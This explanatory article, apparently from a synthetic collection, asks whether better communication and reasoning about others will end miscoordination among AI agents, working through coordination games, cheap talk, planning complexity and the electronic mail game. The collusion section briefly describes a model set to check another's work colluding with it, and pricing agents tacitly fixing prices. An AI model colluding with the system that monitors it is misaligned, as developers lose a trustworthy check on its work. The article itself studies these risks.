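# Will better communication and reasoning about others resolve coordination failures among AI agents?

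## What are miscoordination, conflict and collusion?

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are three ways in which a group of AI agents can produce a bad result even when each agent pursues its own goal competently. An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction from a person, though how much autonomy a system needs to count as one is unsettled. Most of the agents discussed today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. To make a model into an agent, developers give it a goal in ordinary words, tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and usually some record of its earlier steps. They then run it in a loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result, and picks again.

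A company that has trained one model can run many copies of it as agents, which will have to deal with each other and with other companies' agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies what can go wrong by whether the agents have the same goal and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together on it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and their cooperation would have been welcome. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways that are unwanted, as when firms that should compete fix prices instead. The scheme leaves out cases where someone wants agents with completely opposed goals to cooperate, because any gain to one is a loss to another and they have nothing to cooperate about. Hammond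 and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but they warn that the same progress may make conflict and collusion worse.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually represents each of these failures as a table of payoffs. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for one player, and it need not stand for pleasure or money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists define payoffs so that they apply to animals and firms as readily as to people. The tables can therefore be used for software too, where saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that its choices consistently tend towards it.

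### Miscoordination

Two cars meet on a road with no markings. Each driver can keep left or keep right, and each cares only that both make the same choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

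An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by departing alone. If both drivers keep left, either one's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to the right, so this is an equilibrium. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either driver would gain by switching. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. If one driver is equally likely to go either way, the other gets an average of one half on either side and so gains nothing by changing strategy. The drivers still crash half the time in this equilibrium, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

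This game is difficult because it has two good answers, and neither driver can work out from the payoffs alone which one the other will choose. People solve such problems with a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of acting together that works only if everyone follows the same one. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's account requires that everyone conforms to a regularity of behaviour, expects the others to conform, and prefers that everyone conform as long as nearly everyone does. It also requires an alternative regularity that would have worked if nearly everyone had followed it instead. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Later philosophers have criticised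 the common knowledge requirement as too strong.

Hammond and colleagues tested the driving case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one further on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. An image-reading model described each road scene to both, and each chose an action. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, consistently leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers taught the two models opposite habits, a gap like this was almost guaranteed, and the figures do not estimate how often agents clash in practice. The experiment does illustrate how two models can fail to coordinate when each has learned a good rule but the rules are incompatible.

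Agents have the same goal only if they rank every outcome identically. The driving table shows a game between such agents, called a common-interest game, since the two numbers in each cell are equal. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have the same goal in this sense. Their positions are symmetric, and both could be described as "wanting the prize", but the outcome A ranks highest, A holding the prize, is the one B ranks lowest. If they join a team that wins or loses the prize together, their preferences become identical. Human teammates' preferences are seldom identical, since each may also care who scores the winning point.

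AI agents can come closer to the pure case, because a developer can give several of them the same goal. The closest example is a single owner (Hammond and colleagues use the word "principal" for whoever an agent acts for) who runs many agents on one job. The owner might do so because parts of the job have to happen at the same time in different places, because the job is too complex for one agent, or so that others can carry on if one fails. Agents with different owners can also come close. Two self-driving cars on one road might each gain slightly from overtaking the other, but a collision would be so much worse for both that their goals are the same for most purposes.

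AI agents can miscoordinate even when they all work for one owner. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note, argues that even one person needs conventions for dealing with herself over time. In one example, Kate takes a pill during wakeful nights and cannot remember by morning whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping the bottle over after each dose. The earlier Kate and the later Kate want the same thing, but without some fixed signal the later Kate does not know what the earlier one did. The signal is a convention because a tipped bottle could just as well have meant that she had not taken the pill. Forgetful people like Kate are a fair counterexample to the philosopher Andrei Marmor's claim that nobody can have a convention with herself because people are not ignorant of their own past behaviour. Several copies of one model working for one owner are in much the same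 position whenever one copy cannot see what another has done.

### Conflict

The usual example of conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. The payoffs below come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the game. *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, part of the manual for the Axelrod software library, which is based on those tournaments, explains each payoff as five minus the years that suspect spends in prison.

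| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for confessing. If B confesses, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for confessing. A does better by confessing either way, and the same is true for B, so both confess and get 1 each, when mutual silence would have given them 3 each. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either suspect could gain 2 by confessing while the other stays silent.

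This is a mixed-motive game, one in which the agents' goals partly agree and partly clash. Both suspects prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to confess while the other stays silent. Hammond and colleagues define conflict in such games as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could do better without any other doing worse. Mutual confession fits this definition. The outcome of 5 and 0 does not, because the suspect with 0 can do better only if the one with 5 does worse. Conflict in this sense means waste, so an outcome can be grossly unfair without counting as conflict. The definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also cases that nobody would call a fight, such as a fishing ground that its users exhaust. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every diner had one,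 the booking system would be useless to all of them.

Mixed interactions like these are far more common than pure ones. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a catalogue of the 144 games that two players with two options each can face, distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. The catalogue doesn't directly measure how often each game occurs in life, but the paper holds that purely opposed interests are rare there too. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats games of pure common interest as particularly easy because they leave out bargaining, mistrust and deception. If that is right, agents that never miscoordinated would still face most of the problem of cooperation.

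### Collusion

Two sellers offer the same product, and each can set a high price or a low one. If both set high prices, they earn 10 each, and if both set low prices, they earn 4 each. If only one sets a low price, that seller earns 15 and the other sells nothing.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 0 | 4, 4 (equilibrium) |

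For the two sellers, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with the payoffs in the same order. Each does better by charging a low price whatever the other does, and in the only equilibrium both do so and earn 4. If both keep prices high, each earns 6 more at the expense of their customers, who are not in the table. If the customers are counted as a third player, competition is no longer wasteful, because a return to high prices would leave them worse off. Whether cooperation is a success or collusion therefore depends on how it affects people whose payoffs the table may not include.

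Sellers can collude even when competition is the only equilibrium in a single round, because they usually meet more than once. A seller who undercuts today gains 5, but if the rival answers with low prices from then on, the seller loses 6 in every later round. The prospect of that loss can keep prices high without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they call it explicit when the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay clear for AI agents, whose ways of communicating may look nothing like a conversation. They also point out that a pricing program can learn that high prices are profitable without its developer intending it to.

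Agents can collude whether their goals are the same or different. Many proposals for making AI safe set one system to check or oppose another, for instance by having one model look for faults in another's work. If the two models share an aim that their developer does not, their cooperation is the failure. Whether agents share goals distinguishes miscoordination from conflict, but collusion depends on whether the cooperation is wanted.

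### Communication and theory of mind

The two abilities that matter most for the claim that miscoordination will fade are communication and reasoning about others. Communication is the exchange of messages before or during a task, which language-model agents can do in ordinary language. Most of what they can send each other is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Sending the message does not itself lower the speaker's payoff, and the speaker is free to act against it and cannot prove it.

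How much such talk helps depends on the payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to put an applicant, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would also be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If she would prefer the demanding job either way, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing. A promise of silence is likewise worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a suspect who believes the other's promise gains by confessing. Between these extremes are games such as two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Farrell showed that cheap talk helps somewhat in such games, but cannot bring about complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

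Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can fail even when nobody has a motive to lie. If the company ignores what Sally says, she may as well make random noises, and if she makes random noises, the company is right to ignore them. This "babbling" outcome is also an equilibrium. They consider it absurd among people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has reason to mislead. But the usual meaning of words is a convention, and talk can only help to settle other conventions once people share that one.

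Theory of mind, the second ability, is the capacity to represent what others believe, want and intend, including beliefs that one knows to be false. It matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that confessing is better. It matters far more in the driving game, where A's right choice is whatever B is about to choose. Hammond and colleagues rate theory of mind as most valuable where agents can exchange few messages or none. They say that current language-model agents appear to have a form of it, and suggest that agents derived from the same underlying model may find each other easier to predict.

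However, agents that predict each other's choices can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the driver with American habits and the driver with Indian habits each know how the other learned to drive. The first expects the second to go left, so goes left. The second expects the first to go right, so goes right. Neither has allowed for the other adjusting too, so their choices again fail to match.

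## Why would better communication and reasoning about others end miscoordination?

The two drivers who each adopted the other's habit could have coordinated with one message. If the first says "I am keeping right" and the second hears it in time, the second has every reason to keep right too, and the first then has every reason to do as announced. Agents with the same goal have nothing to gain by misleading each other, so when they fail to coordinate, it is usually because one of them doesn't know something. That agent could learn it from the other through better communication, or work it out alone through better reasoning about others.

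Hammond and colleagues consider it "reasonable to expect" that miscoordination will become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable in general, including at exchanging messages and at working out what others will do. They give no date for this and add that miscoordination "may still present risks in the near-term". The claim covers agents whose goals are the same or approximately the same. In a footnote, they treat conflict and collusion separately, as problems that progress may worsen. The claim is supported by argument rather than experiment, with parts of the argument in the pages that follow it and parts in older work on games and teams. The report has more than forty authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

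### Why agents with one goal can trust an announcement

Farrell and Rabin describe a case where talk solves the problem completely. Susan and Roberto leave the same office and want to eat together. The town has three equally good eateries and a worse one by the railway station. Meeting at a good eatery is worth 3 to each, and meeting at the station is worth 1. Whoever eats alone gets 0 at a good eatery and −2 at the station.

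Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Roberto can reason that she would want him to believe this if it were true, but not if she were going somewhere else. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when, as here, the speaker wants to send it if and only if it is true. Roberto can also reason that if Susan thought he believed her, she would still want to go to Eatery 2, because she would expect to find him there. This makes the message self-committing. If it is common knowledge that people believe messages with both properties, Susan will name one of the good places and each of them will get 3.

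Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, points out that adding a round of talk before play does not by itself rule out coordination failure, and describes a disagreement over which announcements listeners should believe. The economist Joseph Farrell held that a message need only be self-committing. The game theorist Robert Aumann held that it must also be self-signalling. His example, as Farrell and Rabin retell it, has two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. Her promise to hunt stag is therefore weak evidence that she will.

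The disagreement makes no difference when the leader and the follower always receive the same payoff as each other. If the leader truthfully reports the action it intends to take, the follower picks the reply that maximizes their shared payoff given that action. A lie would lead the follower to pick a reply suited to some other action, which could at best do equally well, so the leader never gains by lying. If the leader announces its part in the best available outcome, the follower's best reply brings that outcome about, and neither can improve on it. Artemis has a motive to mislead only because her payoff and Calliope's can differ.

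Hammond and colleagues base their general recipe on this reasoning. One agent announces its intended action and the others act accordingly, because the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have no incentive to deviate. With more than two agents, the leader may have to announce more than its own action. If three agents must each take a different one of three tasks, and the leader says only that it will take the first, the other two can still both choose the second. A plan that assigns a task to every agent prevents this, and the incentives stay the same because no agent can raise the shared payoff by departing from the best plan.

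How much an announcement helps depends on the number of agents and conventions. Suppose N agents each choose at random among m equally good conventions, without communicating. Each agent after the first matches it with probability 1/m, so all N agents match with probability m to the power −(N − 1).

| Number of agents | Chance that all match, 2 conventions | Chance that all match, 10 conventions |
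|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 1 billion |

A single announcement that every other agent receives, understands and believes raises each of these probabilities to 100%. But agents can often do better than blind choice without communicating, because they share habits. If each of ten agents independently picks the same familiar option nine times in ten, all ten pick it about 35% of the time. Habit can also lead a group to a worse option. Farrell and Rabin suppose that the station is the obvious meeting point for locals who have forgotten to name one. Susan and Roberto would then meet there and get 1 each, when one remark could have got them 3 each.

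Certain coordination also requires every follower to receive the announcement. If each of nine followers has an independent 1% chance of missing it, and those who miss it fail to match, all ten agents match about 91% of the time. With 99 followers, all 100 agents match about 37% of the time, even before counting the damage that lost messages do to common knowledge.

Someone also has to lead. When two people announce different plans at once, their messages don't settle which plan to follow. Farrell and Rabin compare them to two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side to let each other pass. They add that in a game of pure coordination, the players can solve this problem if they can talk for long enough. If two agents each choose at random between two plans, announce their choices simultaneously, and repeat until they agree, the chance that they still disagree after ten rounds is 1 in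 1,024.

All this assumes identical goals, whereas Hammond and colleagues extend their claim to goals that are only approximately the same. Farrell found that even a small conflict rules out complete coordination, but the loss may also be small. Farrell and Rabin report a 1994 result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get from the other player's favourite equilibrium, because the worst a player can do is give up and say, "You choose." If two agents would each get 3 from their own preferred plan and 2.9 from the other's, neither should expect less than 2.9. The result applies to equilibria that Rabin considers plausible, and it is less reassuring when each round of talk takes time.

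### Planning as if the team were one agent

A leader also needs a good plan to announce, and finding one for a team can be much harder than finding one for a single agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved how much harder in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates from 2000. One of their examples is two robots pushing a box. The robots could stop to exchange information, but that would take time away from pushing, so a planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages based on its own sensor readings.

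Their model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step every agent takes an action, and the current state of the world, the agents' actions and chance determine the next state and a single reward for the team. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. A policy for one agent is a rule that maps its observations so far to its next action, and a joint policy is one such rule for every agent. The question is whether some joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states.

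Bernstein and colleagues showed that the Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed answer in exponential time, meaning that the time can double with each small increase in the problem's size. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. No method can solve the Dec-POMDP problem in polynomial time, the usual standard for a manageable problem, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. When n is 5, an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes 32, while a doubly exponential method that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps takes about 4.3 billion. The same planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, which probably also puts it beyond polynomial time, but exact methods need only exponential time.

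Coordination is difficult because each agent has its own observations. A single agent can condense everything it has seen into one estimate of how likely each state is. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that such estimates are not generally available to a team. Besides the state, each member must consider what the others may have seen and how they will act on it.

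The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is whether square tiles of certain types can cover a large grid when only some types may sit next to each other. In the task, two squares of the grid are chosen at random, each agent learns the position of one, and each names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for instance because the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit. Neither agent knows where the other's square is, so the team can be sure of not losing a point only if both agents follow the same valid covering of the entire grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the task lasts about 40 steps and the covering has more than a million tiles. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit.

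*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies kinds of teams that don't face the worst case. For example, if a team's combined observations reveal the state and no member affects another's surroundings or observations, the team's problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier.

Communication makes a much bigger difference. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages to the model and works out how hard it is to find the best joint policy with and without them.

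| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone can identify the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Only their combined observations identify the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even their combined observations leave doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems are solvable in polynomial time. Communication doesn't change the difficulty in the top and bottom rows, where the agents have nothing to tell each other. In the middle rows, it removes all the added difficulty of having a team instead of a single agent.

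Pynadath and Tambe show that when messages are free, no policy beats having every agent tell the others everything at every step. A team that shares everything can work out what its members would have believed if some had kept quiet or lied, and can act on those beliefs, so it never does worse than a team that communicates that way. Once all the agents have the same information, the team is equivalent to one agent that receives every observation and chooses every action, so its planning problem is an ordinary single-agent one. With free communication and perfect planning, the coordination gap, which is the difference between one agent's success on a whole task and that of several agents sharing it, should therefore disappear.

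The assumptions are strict. The agents share one reward and have no private goals. Sending messages doesn't reduce that reward. Messages arrive at once and without error, and they can carry an agent's entire observation. Every agent remembers everything it has observed and heard. The model of the task and of the communication channel is common knowledge, so no agent doubts that a message has arrived. Pynadath and Tambe accept that communication with no penalty may be rare, but they argue that investing in communication can still be worthwhile wherever sharing every observation is the best policy. Even then, planning may be impractical because the number of states can be enormous.

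When sending a message does carry a penalty, agents must also decide whether to send it. Tambe's earlier program STEAM, which coordinated teams of software agents, used a simple rule for telling teammates that a goal had been reached. An agent sent the message if the probability that the others would otherwise fail to notice, multiplied by the penalty for that failure, exceeded the penalty for sending the message. With a probability of 0.1, a failure penalty of 50 and a message penalty of 2, the agent would send the message because 5 is more than 2. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tended to send too many messages in a significant range of settings. They derived an exact test for the same decision, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the task. With 10 states, 10 possible combined observations and 10 steps, it can involve on the order of 10²⁰ combinations.

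The complexity results also leave out the drivers' problem, because Bernstein and colleagues study a central planner that works out a joint policy and gives each agent its part. If two agents instead plan separately and several joint policies are equally good, each may carry out its part of a different one. The optimistic argument needs two effects of communication. Free communication makes a good plan as easy to find as it would be for one agent, and an announcement gets every agent to use the same plan.

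### Coordinating without talk

Hammond and colleagues expect advances in language modelling to leave fewer settings in which agents fail because they cannot communicate. They make exceptions for split-second decisions and for cases where communication takes too many resources, and they also list complexity and privacy as obstacles to sharing information. Distance can also limit communication. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Signals take between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA sends the rover general guidance and leaves it to navigate on its own.

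An agent that cannot ask its partner what it will do has to predict it. The same paper illustrates the value of prediction with two researchers, Row and Column, choosing between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 (equilibrium) | −0.1, 0 |
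| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows Column's preferences, Row can infer that Column will choose C, and both get their best outcome without communicating. If Row does not know them, Row should choose C only if Row thinks Column is more than about 52% likely to choose C. Otherwise Row should choose D, and both miss their best outcome.

Agents with identical goals already know what their partners prefer, but they still have to work out what a partner has seen, what it believes, and which of several equally good plans it will follow. A partner's actions can reveal some of this. Pynadath and Tambe note that an ordinary action may also serve as a signal. For example, a robot that starts pushing a box to the left gives its partner a good idea of which way to push.

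Agents built on the same underlying model may have a further advantage. An agent can predict a partner by considering what it would do in the partner's place, and this should work better the more similar their designs are. Such pairs are likely to be common. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because the cost of training the best models limits who can build them, while copying them is easy.

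But similarity between agents helps only with some tasks. Two copies that reason identically from identical information will always choose the same side of the road, but they will also always choose the same job when they need to divide two jobs between them. To divide the jobs, they need some difference, such as a name, a number or a random choice, and they need to use it in compatible ways. Experiments are needed to find out how well copies of real models predict each other.

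### What the argument rests on

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* set out much of this reasoning in 2020. It divides the abilities that support cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding and communication address failures caused by wrong or missing information, and commitment addresses failures caused by an inability to make credible promises or threats. The paper cites research that found these to be the only two reasons rational agents fail to cooperate. Agents with identical goals don't need binding promises, since none of them would want to break a promise. If that research is right, they fail to cooperate only because of wrong or missing information, which better communication and understanding address.

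The paper gives a less optimistic account of how easily agents can convey information. Even two individuals with purely common interests and unlimited bandwidth need common ground, the shared background that lets them interpret each other's messages. Scuba divers, for example, agree on a small set of signs before they need them. Many of the artificial agents studied at the time had to develop a code from scratch. Language-model agents start with human languages, which brings them much closer to Farrell and Rabin's assumption that speakers already share a rich language. This is probably the best reason to think that the old theoretical results now apply to real systems. Hammond and colleagues go further and expect that, as AI systems become more capable, incentives to keep information private will limit what they share more than any lack of ability.

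For the argument to hold in practice, several things have to be true of real agents, and evidence can count against each of them:

1. Agents that receive the same instructions have the same goal in practice, and do not differ in what they treat as success.
2. They can reach each other in time, at a cost that does not cancel out the benefit of working together.
3. They notice that something needs coordinating before they act. Hammond and colleagues warn that this may not be obvious in unfamiliar settings.
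4. They interpret messages in the same way, including when they use different tools, and they believe and act on what they read.
5. When several agents propose plans, the group settles on one.
6. When they cannot talk, they predict each other well enough, and their adjustments do not cancel out as the drivers' did.

The forecast also requires that general progress produces these abilities, so agents that met all six conditions would not be enough to establish it. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. A model can therefore improve at mathematics or programming while its developer learns little about whether it has become better at coordinating with others. If the forecast is right, more capable models should coordinate better even without training for it.

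## Why can agents that share a goal talk and still fail?

An announcement gets every agent to use the same plan only if it arrives, and the sender often cannot tell whether it did. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, so neither general will attack unless sure the other will too. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

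General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so he is not yet willing to attack. B receives it, realises that A can't be sure of this, and sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether A will attack, because A won't attack unless the acknowledgement arrives. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then he doesn't know whether B received that message.

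No number of messages solves the problem. Suppose some exchange ended with both generals attacking, and consider the last message that arrived. Its sender could not tell whether it had arrived, so he would have attacked even if it had not. Neither general may attack alone, so the receiver must also have been ready to attack without it. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning eliminates each earlier message until the generals attack without exchanging any. That is impossible, because without a message B would have no reason to attack.

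*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the generals fail because attacking under these rules requires common knowledge that they are attacking, and an unreliable channel can never make the delivery of a message common knowledge. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense, though they can attain weaker versions of it.

### The Electronic Mail Game

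The generals fail because they insist on certainty, while most agents would accept a small risk for a large enough gain. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which agents that weigh risks in this way still fail. Two agents each choose between a routine action and a special one. On most days the routine action is best for both. Occasionally an opportunity arises, and both do better if they take the special action together. An agent that takes the special action alone always loses. On a day with an opportunity, the payoffs might be these:

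| | Agent 2: routine | Agent 2: special |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: routine** | 0, 0 (equilibrium) | 0, −3 |
| **Agent 1: special** | −3, 0 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

Only agent 1 can see whether there is an opportunity. If there is one, its computer automatically sends a message to agent 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability e of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. If e is 1%, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses an action.

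After dozens of confirmations, the special action looks safe. But Rubinstein proved that if agent 1 takes the routine action on ordinary days, neither agent ever takes the special action in equilibrium. The proof goes one message at a time:

1. Agent 2 has received nothing. Either the day is ordinary or the first message went missing. Ordinary days are common and losses are rare, so agent 2 takes the routine action.
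2. Agent 1 has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either its message went missing, which has probability e, or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that its own message went missing is therefore e / (e + (1 − e)e), which simplifies to 1/(2 − e) and is always more than half. If e is 1%, it is 50.25%. In that case agent 2 has received nothing and takes the routine action, so the special action would earn agent 1 at most 2 × 0.4975 − 3 × 0.5025, or about −0.51. The routine action earns 0, so agent 1 takes it.
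3. Agent 2 has received one message, and nothing has come back since it confirmed. By the same calculation, its confirmation has probably gone missing, which would leave agent 1 in the position described in step 2. Agent 1 would then take the routine action, so agent 2 does too.

The same argument applies to every further message. An agent waiting for a reply thinks its partner is more likely than not one step behind, and an agent one step behind takes the routine action, so the waiting agent does too. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically. It also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

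The agents in this game share a goal only approximately. When their actions don't match, the one that took the special action loses 3 and the other loses nothing. If both lost 3, the proof would fail at step 2. In that case, if agent 2 took the special action whenever it had received a message, agent 1, with no confirmation, would expect about −0.51 from the special action and about −1.49 from the routine one, so it would take the special action. In one equilibrium, agent 1 would take the special action on every opportunity, agent 2 would take it after any message, and they would fail to match on only 1% of opportunities. Always taking the routine action would also be an equilibrium, so the agents would still have to settle on the better equilibrium. But the impossibility result depends on an easily overlooked difference in payoffs, and the optimistic forecast covers agents whose goals differ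 by that much.

### When probable belief is enough

In another 1989 paper, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard, common p-belief. Something is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When p is 1, this is close to common knowledge. They showed that if p is close enough to 1, agents can coordinate almost as well as they could with common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* counts their work among the accounts that are more plausible where strict common knowledge seems impossible.

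Rubinstein's agents don't meet this standard, because each always thinks it less than 50% likely that its partner is as far along as it is. They would meet it if they sent fewer confirmations. Suppose agent 1's computer sends one message and agent 2's computer never replies. Agent 1 then believes with probability 99% that the message arrived, because it would hear nothing either way. If agent 2 acts on the message, the special action earns agent 1 an average of 2 × 0.99 − 3 × 0.01, or 1.95, so both take it. They coordinate on 99% of opportunities, and the arrangement works for any loss rate below 40%. Automatic confirmations do harm because a missing reply raises the chance that the first message was lost from 1% to just over 50%.

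Another remedy is to inform both agents in the same way. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator tells both players which game they are in, and they can coordinate on the risky, more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) describes an attack problem in which common knowledge, as traditionally defined, never arises, but the players' best equilibrium still produces a successful attack whenever there is an opportunity for one.

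Agents that are slightly less than perfectly rational can also avoid this failure. Rubinstein's proof requires each agent to follow a chain of reasoning that grows with the number of messages, and to expect its partner to do the same. Suppose an agent of theory-of-mind order 0 takes the special action whenever it knows of an opportunity, and an agent of each higher order responds optimally to a partner one order below. Two agents of order 10 take the special action once each computer has sent six messages, which happens on about 90% of opportunities if 1% of messages are lost. Two agents of order 100 wait for 51 messages each and coordinate on only about 36%, so deeper reasoning about a partner makes coordination less likely in this game.

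### The stag hunt and Aumann's objection

Agents can also fail to coordinate when every message arrives. In Artemis and Calliope's game, known as the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 9 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. If Calliope hunts stag with probability q, Artemis expects 9q from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) from hunting rabbits, so stag is better only if q is more than 7/8. Artemis might hunt rabbits because she thinks Calliope could misread the plan, make a mistake or doubt her in turn.

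The risk grows with the size of the team. Suppose the stag escapes if any hunter fails to do her part, and each hunter has an independent 1% chance of failing. In a team of 14, a hunter's 13 partners all do their part about 87.8% of the time, which is just enough to make hunting stag worthwhile. In a team of 15, the figure is 86.9%, so each hunter does better hunting rabbits.

In 1990 Aumann objected that talk cannot supply the missing confidence, because Artemis would promise to hunt stag whatever she planned to do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes him as saying that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell replied that this objection is compelling if Artemis has already chosen rabbits when she speaks. But if she speaks before she decides, she may expect Calliope to believe her, and hunting stag is then her own best choice.

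Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, give a different reason to expect talk to help. In one of their games, the first player can take a safe 10, or try for 11 and get 0 if the second player chooses badly. The second player always does better by choosing well, so if the first player were certain he was rational, she would try for 11 without any discussion. But if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that he will choose badly, she should take the 10. Hearing him say that he will choose well reduces that doubt, even though a rational player would have said so anyway.

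Ellingsen and Östling build this idea into a model in which players reason a limited number of steps and tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. They find that in any two-player common-interest game, talk brings about the best equilibrium if both players reason at least two steps. For larger groups, this result requires further conditions on the payoffs. The model assumes that the players speak a common language.

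How payoffs are shared also matters. Suppose a developer gives Artemis and Calliope the average of their two payoffs, so that a mismatch is worth 4 to each. Hunting stag is then the better choice whenever the other hunter is more than 3/8 likely to do the same, down from 7/8, and neither agent gains from a false promise. Even agents working for one owner can face a stag hunt if the owner scores each on its own results.

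### What people do when they can talk

In experiments with people, talk usually helps in stag hunts, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared play with no messages, with a message from one player, and with simultaneous messages from both. In its stag hunt, the safe action always earned 800 points, while the risky one earned 1,000 if both players took it and 0 otherwise. A player who took the safe action had nothing to gain from influencing the other's choice, so Aumann's objection did not apply.

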